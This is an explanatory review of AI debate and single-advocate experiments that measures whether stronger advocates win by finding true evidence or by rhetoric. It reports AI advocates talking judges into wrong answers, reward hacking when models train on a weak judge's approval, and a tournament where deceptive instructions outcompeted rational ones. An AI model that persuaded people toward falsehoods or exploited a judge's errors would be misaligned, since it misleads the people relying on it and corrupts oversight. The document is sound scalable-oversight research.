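# Telling better arguments from better rhetoric when the stronger advocate wins

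## What has to be separated, and why a win rate cannot do it

When two advocates argue for opposite answers before a judge, the more skilled one usually wins. An advocate is a person or AI system that argues for an assigned answer, and a judge is a person or AI system that considers the arguments and picks an answer. Suppose two advocates each win 70 of their 100 cases. One of them notices decisive evidence that other people miss. In a dispute over what started a warehouse fire, for instance, this advocate finds a power log showing that the suspect heater had been off for two hours. The other just sounds sure. Their win rates are identical, but anyone who relies on the verdicts has good reason to trust only the ones won by evidence.

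The advocate who found the log is good at merit-finding, the ability to find reasons that are true, relevant and bear on which answer is correct. Rhetorical skill is the ability to move a judge by means that would work equally well for a wrong answer. An experimenter can therefore tell the two apart with ground-truth cases, which are questions whose correct answer the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Suppose each advocate is assigned the correct answer in 50 cases and a wrong answer in another 50. In an invented example, the merit-finder wins 48 cases when right and 22 when wrong, since even a wrong answer usually has some evidence in its favour, and the confident advocate wins 35 of each. Both win 70 cases out of 100, but they differ in discrimination, which is how much more often a judge follows an advocate who is right than one who is wrong. Discrimination is 52 percentage points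 for the merit-finder and zero for the confident advocate, so a judge who listened only to the confident advocate would be right no more often than by tossing a coin.

### Scoring advocates and judges

Experimenters mostly use two arrangements. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers before one judge. In the single-advocate setting, one advocate argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this second setting to research on AI debate under the name "consultancy", which the AI literature still uses. In that study, the advocate had a 50% chance of being assigned the correct answer, and the judge could reply and ask questions.

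The win rate is the share of cases in which the judge picks the advocate's assigned answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a raw win rate partly reflects the luck of the draw. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, deal with this by having each pair of advocates argue the same questions again with the sides exchanged, and then averaging. From many such pairings they calculate an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. Each advocate gets one number, E, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often one advocate beats the other:

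$$\text{win rate of 1 against 2} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

A win rate of 70% corresponds to a rating gap of about 147 points. The rating is useful because it accounts for the strength of the opposition, which a bare win rate ignores. But the formula doesn't include the correct answer. Khan and colleagues consider that an advantage because they want a measure that still works on questions without an answer key.

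Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer, so the experimenter needs an answer key to measure it. It can vary independently of the win rate. Khan and colleagues measure it in debates between two copies of the same AI model. If the copies exchange sides, each must win about half the time however good or bad the judge is, while judge accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. Interpreting accuracy also requires a baseline, because a judge may have known the answer before the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore ask their judges for an answer both before and after the debate.

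In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) use appeal cases on which the real judges split, so there is no agreed answer to score against. They assign AI advocates to random sides and measure how far each advocate's win rate departs from 50%. An advocate who wins 70 of 100 cases against a given rival yields a score of 0.20, and the maximum is 0.50. Random assignment rules out the explanation that the winner drew the better cases, but not the explanation that the winner had better rhetoric. In *Judge Dread?*, a plain-language account of the study, Suttle (2026) writes that the judges' preferences must reflect the "form or content" of the arguments, and a win rate cannot show which. A score of zero is also ambiguous. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge with firm and well-founded views would produce it, and so would a judge who cannot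 tell a good argument from a bad one and picks at random.

### The premise behind AI debate

Courts and debating competitions have long faced this ambiguity, although a debating judge scores the arguments while a court has to decide the underlying question. In AI, the ambiguity affects what a system learns. People train AI systems by judging their outputs, but some outputs are too hard for people to judge. To address this problem, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training through a zero-sum game. Two AI agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human decides who wins.

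"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge would have been happy to stop, but would have missed something that the opponent had a motive to point out.

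The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, so winning is evidence of truth. Irving and colleagues support the claim with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Suppose the judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but cannot count all the primes below some enormous x. One agent states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The opponent names that half, the first agent splits it again, and they repeat this until the dispute is about one number, which the judge can check. More generally, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, to quick computations)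 can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks a single agent's answer can settle only problems in NP, those whose solutions have a short proof.

Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and treat the claim about lying as an empirical question for each setting. They list many worries, including that human judges tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that an agent much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies the opponent cannot refute. One of their headings reads "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", and their reply is partly a hope that being convincing will come to mean revealing subtle arguments "rather than misleading salesmanship". In their game, neither agent has to lie, because each chooses its own answer and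 both may choose the same one. For experiments, though, they recommend making one agent honest and the other a liar, which is why most later studies assign the sides.

This hope matters because the judge's verdict is the training signal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. Each solution receives eight independent votes, and the reward is the share that are favourable, so six favourable votes earn 0.75. This reward is effectively a win rate, and training raises it by any available means. If the judge makes systematic errors, the model can learn to exploit them, and approval then rises while correctness falls, which researchers call reward hacking. Michael and colleagues write that when evaluators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their approval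 merely teaches a model to *sound* truthful.

### Channel and direction

"Better arguments or better rhetoric?" combines two questions. The first, about channel, is whether the stronger advocate's advantage works through content or delivery. Content is the claims, evidence and inferences in an argument, however they are worded. Delivery is wording, tone, order, length and responsiveness, with the content held fixed. The second question, about direction, is whether the advantage moves judges toward the correct answer.

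An answer about channel does not settle direction, though people tend to assume it does. Suttle and Lillis come close to this assumption when they describe two ways one advocate might outdo another. An advocate might raise a point the rival missed, which plausibly improves the decision, or make the same point more convincingly, which in their view adds no information that could improve it. This is a reasonable first guess, but both halves can fail. The warehouse fire shows how, if faulty wiring caused it and the heater did not.

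| | Toward the correct answer (wiring) | Toward the wrong answer (heater) |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Sound content: an advocate produces the log that shows the heater off two hours before the fire. | Misleading content: an advocate lists three genuine complaints about the heater from earlier years and leaves out the log. |
| **Delivery** | Delivery that clarifies: an advocate puts the log entry next to the time of the alarm, where an earlier draft had them four pages apart. | Delivery that distorts: an advocate restates the same three complaints in engineering jargon and a tone of complete certainty. |

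So content is not the same as merit. Every complaint in the speech about the heater is true. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe that even when the claims and the verdict are correct, an advocate can still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They are concerned with what else a judge absorbs on the way to a right verdict, but an advocate whose answer is wrong has the same freedom. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) model public debates as contests of content and style together, and they suppose that some topics favour one side however the speaker presents them. In a debate on the death penalty, the execution of innocent people helps the abolitionists and the gory details of a murder help their opponents. Both topics are content, but "strong" content in this model means content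 that persuades, and a topic can persuade without being a good reason.

Delivery is also not the same as manipulation. A judge who missed the point of the log when it sat four pages from the alarm time can now see it, and only the order changed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Manipulation therefore appears in both rows of the table, since misrepresentation concerns content and exploiting a bias is often done through delivery. The paper also separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome, because a manipulative conversation can leave a person with a harmless belief. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence, according to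 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That makes it harder to judge whether an attempt is manipulative than to measure its direction when somebody has the answer key.

Measuring it takes more than one case, though. Jargon could help the advocate for the wiring just as much, and a judge impressed by it would then reach the right answer for a poor reason. To find out what jargon does in general, an experimenter has to give it to both sides. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) does this using debates about detective stories with known culprits. It applies each rhetorical device sometimes to the side that accuses the culprit and sometimes to the side that accuses an innocent suspect. A device that helps both sides equally is rhetorical skill in the sense defined above, while one that helps the true side more does some clarifying.

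Content and delivery are also harder to separate in practice than in the table. Liu and colleagues give their AI debaters a content plan (what to argue, and from which evidence) and a separate style plan (how to express it). They could vary the jargon by changing only the style plan, but to make a speech longer they had to add a supporting reason to the content plan. Confidence is also hard to separate from content, since "the heater certainly caused it" and "the heater probably caused it" differ in tone but also make different claims.

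The available designs divide up the two questions as follows.

- Ground-truth cases with a single advocate answer the question of direction, by way of discrimination.
- Debates on ground-truth cases also answer direction: they test whether judge accuracy rises as the advocates get better at winning.
- Argument swapping, in which one advocate delivers the content that another advocate found, answers channel.
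- Restyling, which means rewriting an argument to change its delivery and keep its content, answers channel, and direction too if the experimenter restyles both right and wrong answers.
- Limits on the number and accuracy of claims answer channel, by testing how much of an advantage comes from content such as claim density (the number of fact-checkable claims an advocate makes in a conversation).
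- Blinded expert ratings, in which experts assess arguments without knowing who wrote them or which side won, give an indirect answer on direction where no key exists.

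## Cases with known answers: one advocate assigned to be right or wrong

An experimenter can test whether an advocate's skill favours the truth by having the advocate argue alone, sometimes for the correct answer and sometimes for a wrong one. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that most earlier work on AI persuasion covered only truthful persuasion. For example, Costello and colleagues used GPT-4 to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Both conditions are necessary because an advocate with good reasons would succeed at that, but so might one who could have talked the same people into the conspiracy.

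### The procedure

1. Choose questions that have verifiable answers and that judges find hard. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, wrote 30 two-answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They tried them on 90 students, who got 47% right, about what guessing would give. Carro and colleagues instead chose developments in science and technology that few people follow, such as mirror-image molecules. They took true statements from reliable sources and wrote false ones of similar length and detail, so that judges could not spot the right answer by its look.
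2. Ask the judge for an answer and a confidence rating before the advocate says anything.
3. Assign the advocate's side at random and keep it from the judge. Better still, run both sides of every question, as Khan and colleagues did.
4. Repeat all this with a stronger or weaker advocate, using the same questions and the same limits on time and length.

### Discrimination and what it should do

Let $c_R$ be the advocate's win rate when right and $c_W$ the win rate when wrong. (Researchers often call these compliance rates.) Discrimination is the difference between them:

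$$D = c_R - c_W$$

If the advocate is right in half the cases, $D$ also fixes judge accuracy. The judge is correct after following a right advocate or refusing a wrong one, so

$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{c_R + (1 - c_W)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{D}{2}$$

The invented merit-finder's 52 points thus mean an accuracy of 76%.

If a stronger advocate is better than a weaker one only at finding real merits, the stronger advocate does better when assigned the right answer and no better when assigned the wrong one, so discrimination rises by the full gain. If the stronger advocate is better only at rhetoric, the gain is equal on both sides and discrimination doesn't change. Real advocates will usually fall somewhere in between, because wrong answers also have some genuine evidence to find. A stronger advocate can also gain more when wrong than when right, for instance if the weaker one was simply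 a bad liar.

The comparison doesn't show whether better arguments or better rhetoric produced the gain, because discrimination between true and false answers would also rise if the stronger advocate only made the same points more clearly and clarity helped true answers more than false ones.

### A worked example: Claude against paid humans

Liu, Salvi and colleagues ran this comparison in February 2025 with 1,242 people. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-option questions and 354 served as human advocates. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human advocate or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. Each question had a random tag, visible only to the advocate, showing which answer to argue for. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human advocates earned £10 bonuses.

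| | Paid humans | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate when right | 85.13% | 88.61% | 3.48 | 0.31 |
| Win rate when wrong | 35.36% | 45.67% | 10.31 | 0.43 |
| Discrimination | 49.8 points | 42.9 points | −6.8 | −0.12 |

In percentage points, Claude's win rate rose above the humans' by three times as much when it was wrong as when it was right, but this is a ceiling effect. The humans already won 85% of the time when they were right, so Claude could gain at most 15 points there, against 65 when arguing for wrong answers. Taken at face value, the result would be worse than pure rhetoric, because the gap between win rates for right and wrong answers narrowed.

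Log-odds largely correct for it. The log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a step of fixed size in log-odds moves the percentage a lot near the middle of the scale and only a little near the ends. The two gains become

$$\text{right: } \ln\frac{0.8861}{0.1139} - \ln\frac{0.8513}{0.1487} = 2.05 - 1.74 = 0.31$$

$$\text{wrong: } \ln\frac{0.4567}{0.5433} - \ln\frac{0.3536}{0.6464} = -0.17 + 0.60 = 0.43$$

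The gain when wrong is now only 1.4 times the gain when right. If Claude had pushed equally hard on both sides, by 0.43, the humans' 85.1% would have risen to 89.8%, a gain of 4.7 points, and discrimination would still have fallen by 5.6 points. So the ceiling accounts for roughly four fifths of the fall.

The remaining imbalance is too unstable to mean much, because its size and even its sign change with the choice of questions and method. A third of the question pool consisted of forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks, which had no known answer when the advocates argued about them. Without the forecasts, the same calculation gives gains of 0.59 when the advocate is right and 0.53 when wrong, even though discrimination in points still falls, from 61.5 to 54.0. Liu, Salvi and colleagues also dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers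 got right. On the remaining 42, the average win rates give gains of 0.20 when right and 0.39 when wrong, while a statistical model of the individual answers gives 0.43 and 0.49. No version shows gains concentrated in the cases where the advocate is right, as merit-finding would produce, and most are fairly close to the equal gains of a rhetorician.

That doesn't prove Claude's reasons were no better than the humans'. The experimenters told the advocates the correct answers, and many questions were trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Such questions don't require much evidence or reasoning, so an advocate who was good at either had little chance to use that skill.

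Differences in delivery may explain some of Claude's advantage. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. In an exploratory analysis of five language features, only the density of words like "completely" and "totally" explained a statistically significant part of the advantage, 1.4 points out of about 8. Even this is doubtful, because DeepSeek v3, tested in a follow-up experiment, used such words more often than Claude and persuaded less. Both models are now old (the Claude version dates from October 2024), so their scores are more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for judging current AI.

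Quiz takers also got better at telling when Claude was wrong as the quiz went on. Claude's win rate when wrong fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its win rate when right barely changed. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident of a correct answer while Claude argued against it later followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human advocate made almost no difference.

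### Track records, feedback and confidence

Jones and colleagues studied this kind of learning in four experiments published in November 2026. Participants first answered the 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advocate and answered those again. In the first four conversations, the advocate built up a track record that was "helpful" (always right), "mixed" (right half the time) or "unhelpful" (always wrong). In the fifth, the advocate always opposed the participant's first answer.

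| Experiment | Judges | Feedback on the correct answer | Fifth question | Advocate's win rate on the fifth question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | One the judge was unsure of | Helpful 95%, mixed 80%, unhelpful 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | One the judge was unsure of | Helpful 90%, mixed 88%, unhelpful 89% |
| 3 | 420 students, half of them with a one-line hint instead of a conversation | For about half | The judge's most confident correct answer | In conversation with feedback: helpful 67%, unhelpful 21%. Without feedback: helpful 38%, unhelpful 48% |
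| 4 | 263 adults recruited online | Yes | One the judge was confident about, rightly or wrongly | AI: helpful 90%, mixed 55%. Human: helpful 51%, mixed 45% |

The AI advocate was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, and both are older models too. Feedback made a large difference. Without it, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is within chance). Participants mostly trusted the AI from the first conversation, rather than slowly coming to trust a good advocate, and lost that trust only when feedback exposed its mistakes. In the first experiment, the unhelpful AI still won 61% of the time after feedback had exposed four mistakes.

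The first two experiments showed no advantage for truth on the fifth question. In the first experiment, the AI won 76% of the time when right and 82% when wrong, a difference within chance, and the judges' accuracy went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. In the opening conversations of the same two experiments, however, the AI won 84% of disagreements when right and 57% when wrong. The judges' confidence had changed between the early questions and the fifth, from an average above 90% to just over 20%.

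Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 disagreements with an AI from all four experiments, using only conversations in which judges could not tell from the AI's track record whether it was right. Truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among judges who had been 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. Nearly all of the larger advantage came from judges who had started out right and kept their answer. The AI's estimated chance of talking judges out of a correct answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence, while its chance of correcting a wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%.

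Confidence alone doesn't make judges better at telling true advice from false, though. In the third experiment, AI hints that only named an answer were no more persuasive when true than when false, even though the judges were just as sure of their first answers. A plausible explanation is that a conversation gives a judge something to test, such as a bad calculation or a contradiction. Participants were also overconfident, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

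The fourth experiment also compares a stronger advocate with a weaker one, with win rates well below 100%. On the fifth question, GPT-5 won 78% of the time when right and 63% when wrong, while the human advocates won 65% and 33%. Discrimination was therefore 15 points for GPT-5 and 32 for the humans. In log-odds, GPT-5's gains over the humans were 0.65 when right and 1.24 when wrong, so this time the larger gain when wrong remains after the correction. The difference between the two gains is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it could be due to chance. The humans' higher discrimination may also have arisen because they were bad at arguing for things they didn't believe.

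### Advocates who argue falsehoods half-heartedly

The human advocates in that experiment had answered every question before they learned which side to take. When they argued against their own first answer, they won 74% of the time if the assigned side was right and 26% if it was wrong. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. Most of the gap between their win rates on the right and wrong sides thus came from failing to argue convincingly for claims they thought were false. A low win rate on the wrong side can therefore reflect an advocate's difficulty in defending a claim they don't believe, rather than the merit of the arguments.

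AI advocates have a version of the same problem. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the AI openly gave up its assigned position in 8% of conversations when that position was false, and in one of 1,467 conversations when it was true. Nearly half of all the AI's concessions came from one question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, in which the false side had to maintain that the starter reaches half its ten-day size on day five (the correct answer is day nine). The AI almost always lost when it conceded. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so part of an apparent drop in discrimination from older to newer models could come from newer models following instructions more faithfully. It is harder to detect when a model argues weakly without conceding, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue better for the side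 they already believe.

One fix is to exclude conversations with concessions. When Jones and colleagues did this, the overall advantage of arguing for the truth shrank from 0.55 to 0.43 in log-odds and just missed statistical significance, while the effect of confidence grew slightly. But excluding these conversations introduces a bias, because a well-informed judge may have forced the concession, and the exclusion then removes cases that favor the truth. It seems best to report the results with and without these conversations. It also helps to tell AI advocates explicitly that they may lie, as both research teams did, and to pay human advocates equally for wins on either side.

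### Judges who already know, and questions that mislead

Suppose a judge ignores the advocate altogether and would get a share $p$ of the questions right alone. That judge agrees with a right advocate in a share $p$ of cases and with a wrong one in a share $1-p$, which gives

$$D_0 = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

In the study by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, quiz takers without an advocate got 70.2% right, so an advocate whom everyone ignored would have scored about 40 points of discrimination. The raw scores in the worked example therefore make both advocates look better than they were. Averaged across the cases in which the advocate was right and wrong, quiz takers' accuracy was 70.2% with the humans and 68.8% with Claude, no better than the accuracy of those who had no advocate.

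An experimenter who records judges' first answers can calculate discrimination both before and after the conversation. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recorded them in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which includes 448 sessions in which a lone GPT-4o argued about factual claims concerning COVID-19. When GPT-4o was right and the judge had been wrong, it won the judge over 74.7% of the time (62 of 83). When it was wrong and the judge had been right, it succeeded 50.7% of the time (71 of 140). It misled more judges than it corrected because more of them had started out right. With the sessions in which it agreed with the judge's first answer included, discrimination works out at 22.8 points before the conversations and 21.3 after them.

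The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study started with discrimination closest to zero. They were 51.25% accurate before talking to a lone Claude Opus 4.5, a newer advocate, and 48.75% accurate afterwards. The change is well within chance, and discrimination remained near zero. An advocate that added useful information on balance should have raised it.

Looking for hard questions risks selecting some that are hard only because they mislead people. In one question from Jones and colleagues, a person in a canoe in a swimming pool drops a rock into the water, and the judge has to say whether the water level rises or falls. It falls, because the rock displaces its weight in water while it's in the canoe but only its volume once it sinks. Only 19% of the students in the trial run got this right, so $D_0$ is minus 62 points. The wrong answer is easier to argue for because the advocate can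 agree with people's intuition instead of teaching them physics. For some conversations, these experiments selected answers that participants held confidently and wrongly, which brings in more questions like this.

The quiz by Liu, Salvi and colleagues has the opposite problem. One question was whether Neil or Lassie Armstrong first landed on the moon, and hardly any advocate could persuade people that it was Lassie. Having both advocates argue the same questions removes the baseline from the comparison, but some questions may still reward one kind of skill more than another. An experimenter should therefore aim for questions that are each answered with about 50% accuracy, because an average of 50% could come from a mixture of trick questions and easy ones.

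### Why truth does worst without an opponent

One reason is arithmetic. If a lone advocate is right half the time, the overall win rate $W$ is the average of $c_R$ and $c_W$. Since $c_R$ cannot exceed 100%,

$$D = 2(c_R - W) \le 2(1 - W)$$

An advocate who wins 70% of cases can have a discrimination of at most 60 points. The limit falls to 20 points at a win rate of 90% and to zero at 100%. A lone advocate who keeps getting more persuasive must therefore eventually push judges' accuracy back toward chance, however good the reasons are. Debates between two copies of the same advocate avoid this limit because the average win rate stays at 50%.

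Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge's accuracy fell well before that extreme, as lone AI advocates won more often. They strengthened the advocates by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. This helped advocates for wrong answers more than advocates for right ones.

The other reason is that a lone advocate decides what the judge gets to see. In the warehouse fire, the judge would have to suspect that the power log exists before asking for it. Apart from the advocate's own scruples, the only check on a false case is what the judge already knows, and people usually seek advice when they don't know much. An opponent adds another check. Rahman and colleagues compared the two arrangements for judges who began with low confidence. The opponent helped mainly by keeping judges from being talked out of correct answers. Among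 those whose first answer was correct, 40.7% abandoned it after hearing a lone advocate, compared with 11.8% after a debate. Among those who began with a wrong answer, 53.6% corrected it with the lone advocate and 61.5% with the debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

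## Opposed advocates: does judge accuracy rise as they get better at winning?

An opponent can produce the power log that a lone advocate would leave out. But the skills an advocate uses to expose a false case may also help it build one, so adding an opponent doesn't guarantee that better advocates lead to better verdicts. To test whether they do, an experimenter first runs a tournament and rates the advocates by how often they win, without looking at which answers are correct. Each advocate then debates an equally skilled opponent, usually a copy of itself, on new questions, and the experimenter plots judge accuracy against the rating.

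If judge accuracy rises with the advocates' ratings, whatever makes them better at winning helps the true side more than the false side. If accuracy stays flat, the skill helps both sides equally, and if it falls, the skill helps the false side more. Because the ratings depend only on winning, a rise would support the hope that training AI systems to win debates can make them truthful.

### Where the slope comes from

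Khan and colleagues give each advocate two Elo ratings, one for debates in which it defends the correct answer ($E^C$) and one for debates in which it defends an incorrect answer ($E^I$). When two copies of an advocate meet, one of them has the first rating and the other has the second. Judge accuracy is the win rate of the copy that is right, which the Elo formula predicts to be

$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I - E^C)/400}}$$

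Accuracy here depends only on the gap between the two ratings. It is 50% when the gap is zero, 64% at 100 points, and 76% at 200 points. In the invented example below, two advocates have nearly the same win rate but very different gaps.

| | Rating when right | Rating when wrong | Win rate against the novice | Judge accuracy between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 | −50 | 50% | 57% |
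| Merit-finder | 200 | 50 | 69% | 70% |
| Rhetorician | 150 | 100 | 70% | 57% |

The rhetorician has 150 points more than the novice whether its side is right or wrong, so the extra points cancel out when two rhetoricians debate. The merit-finder has 200 points more than the novice when its side is right and 100 more when it is wrong. When two merit-finders debate, the right side therefore gains a net 100 points, and judges pick the right side more often than they do with two novices.

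Matching advocates of equal skill hides the danger of a mismatch, though. If a merit-finder rated 50 defends the wrong answer against a novice rated 0, it wins 57% of the time, so the judge gets only 43% of these cases right. The rise in accuracy therefore applies to contests between equals. AI developers can arrange those by copying a model, but the two sides in a lawsuit often don't have equally good lawyers.

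A rising line also doesn't show why judge accuracy improves. Advocates may be explaining familiar logs more clearly, or finding logs that nobody else had noticed. A flat line is ambiguous too, because the judge may already know the answers, or may be unable to follow the arguments no matter how skilled the advocates are.

### A rising line when the judge can't read the story

In 2024, Khan and colleagues published the first clear result showing judge accuracy rising as advocates got better at winning. They used questions about science-fiction stories, and only the advocates could read the story. Each question had two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The advocates argued over three rounds and quoted from the story. Software marked quotations as verified if they matched the text exactly, and the experimenters told judges to trust only those. Because AI judges favoured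 longer arguments and answers in certain positions, the experimenters also limited the length of arguments and showed those judges each debate twice, with the positions swapped.

Khan and colleagues built 20 advocates of varying skill from four AI models, all since surpassed. Some advocates used the most persuasive of several drafts, as in the single-advocate experiments, and others revised a draft after a model had criticised it. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, judged the tournament on 291 questions and debates between copies of the same advocate on 400 others. Advocates with higher ratings had a larger advantage when they argued for the correct answer, and their debates led to more accurate verdicts. So this kind of optimisation made judges more accurate in debates, although it had made them less accurate with a lone advocate.

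With the strongest advocates, judge accuracy was as follows.

| Judge | No help | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

By the formula above, the 76% for AI judges means that advocates' ratings were about 200 points higher when they argued for the right answer than when they argued for the wrong one. An AI judge that could read the story got 92.5% of the questions right, so debate closed well over half of the accuracy gap between a judge that knows nothing about the story and one that can read it.

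The evidence that judge accuracy rises with advocate skill comes only from AI judges. The human judges in the final test saw only debates between the strongest advocates, so their results can't show how accuracy changes with skill. The trend for AI judges also depends heavily on the difference between weak and strong models, since the choice of model affected an advocate's rating more than the drafting method did. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that it is unclear whether accuracy rises or falls with skill among the advocates at GPT-4's level.

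The stronger advocates seem to have won partly through better content. They used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker advocates made up quotations more often. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the advocate for the right answer had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations.

But these quotations may also have given the advocate who was right a built-in advantage. Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the advocates could only quote and others in which they could only argue. The AI judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the advocate who was wrong. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the verification tool, this advocate could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would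 have no way to find out.

Under these rules, someone would have certified every log in the warehouse fire case as genuine, the complete set would point to the wiring, and only the lawyers could read it. Better lawyers would then search the logs more thoroughly, and what they found would tend to favour the side that was right. This is merit-finding, but we can't infer from it what better advocates do when the judge has all the evidence and finds it hard to reason about, or when nobody can certify the evidence.

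A later experiment with the same kind of task also found that judge accuracy rose steeply with advocates' ratings. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) wrote 35 sets of instructions for advocates, in families such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Over 20 generations, they discarded the half that won least and had an AI model write variations on the rest. In one run, the final ratings correlated with judge accuracy at 0.892, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. That run used only ten questions, and the correlation includes a family deliberately bred to be bad at persuasion. Including such advocates makes the correlation look stronger, since almost any judge does better without them. In another run, instructions to deceive overtook instructions to be rational in the last two generations. So a tournament can favour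 deceptive tactics even where higher-rated advocates tend to produce more accurate verdicts.

### When the judge has the same information

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate much more broadly, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks had a text that only the advocates could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had everything the advocates had. One set of very difficult science questions appeared in both forms, with and without an article that explained the answer. The judges were all AI models, most of them weaker than the advocates.

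Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single advocate on every task, but Kenton and colleagues point out that this comparison is easy for debate to win, because their single advocate argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline. Debate improved on it when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but otherwise gave weaker judges a small advantage or none.

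Accounts differ on how broadly judge accuracy rises with advocate skill. Kenton and colleagues summarize their own results as showing that stronger advocates raised judge accuracy across a range of tasks, though by less than in earlier studies. Arnesen and colleagues read the same results more narrowly, saying the pattern held for reading comprehension but failed to replicate on other kinds of task. A separate replication supports the narrower reading. Seven AI advocates debated 100 school mathematics questions before four AI judges, and the advocates who won more often did not reliably lead judges to more accurate verdicts.

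The 2024 experiments also let advocates choose which answer to defend, which is closer to the original proposal for AI debate. A lone advocate convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. With an opponent arguing for the other answer, the judge was slightly less accurate when the first advocate had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly. That is probably a good trade for training, because a judge who approves an AI system's confident mistakes teaches the system to repeat them.

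*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why an opponent helps in some settings and not in others, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI model proposed a solution and defended it. A critic then said whether it agreed and argued for its view, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree, so this was not strictly a debate between assigned sides. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution in full.

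Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. The first combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct solutions the judge recognised, and the second does the same for incorrect solutions. A judge who approved everything would score badly because the average includes incorrect solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

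In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had joined in. It took the critic's objection on trust and summarised it. A false objection will sway such a judge about as easily as a true one, so its effect is rhetorical in the sense this report uses.

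On the programming problems, a wider gap in problem-solving ability between the two models didn't make a benefit more likely. The only pairing that benefited had the smallest gap between the two models' own success rates, 8.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 and 13.2 for the others. But of all five pairings, the three that benefited were also the most capable, so Elasky and colleagues can't cleanly separate their two conditions from general ability. With so few pairings, they call the conditions a well-supported hypothesis rather than a rule. They also couldn't tell which condition mattered more, because both held in those three pairings and both failed in the other two.

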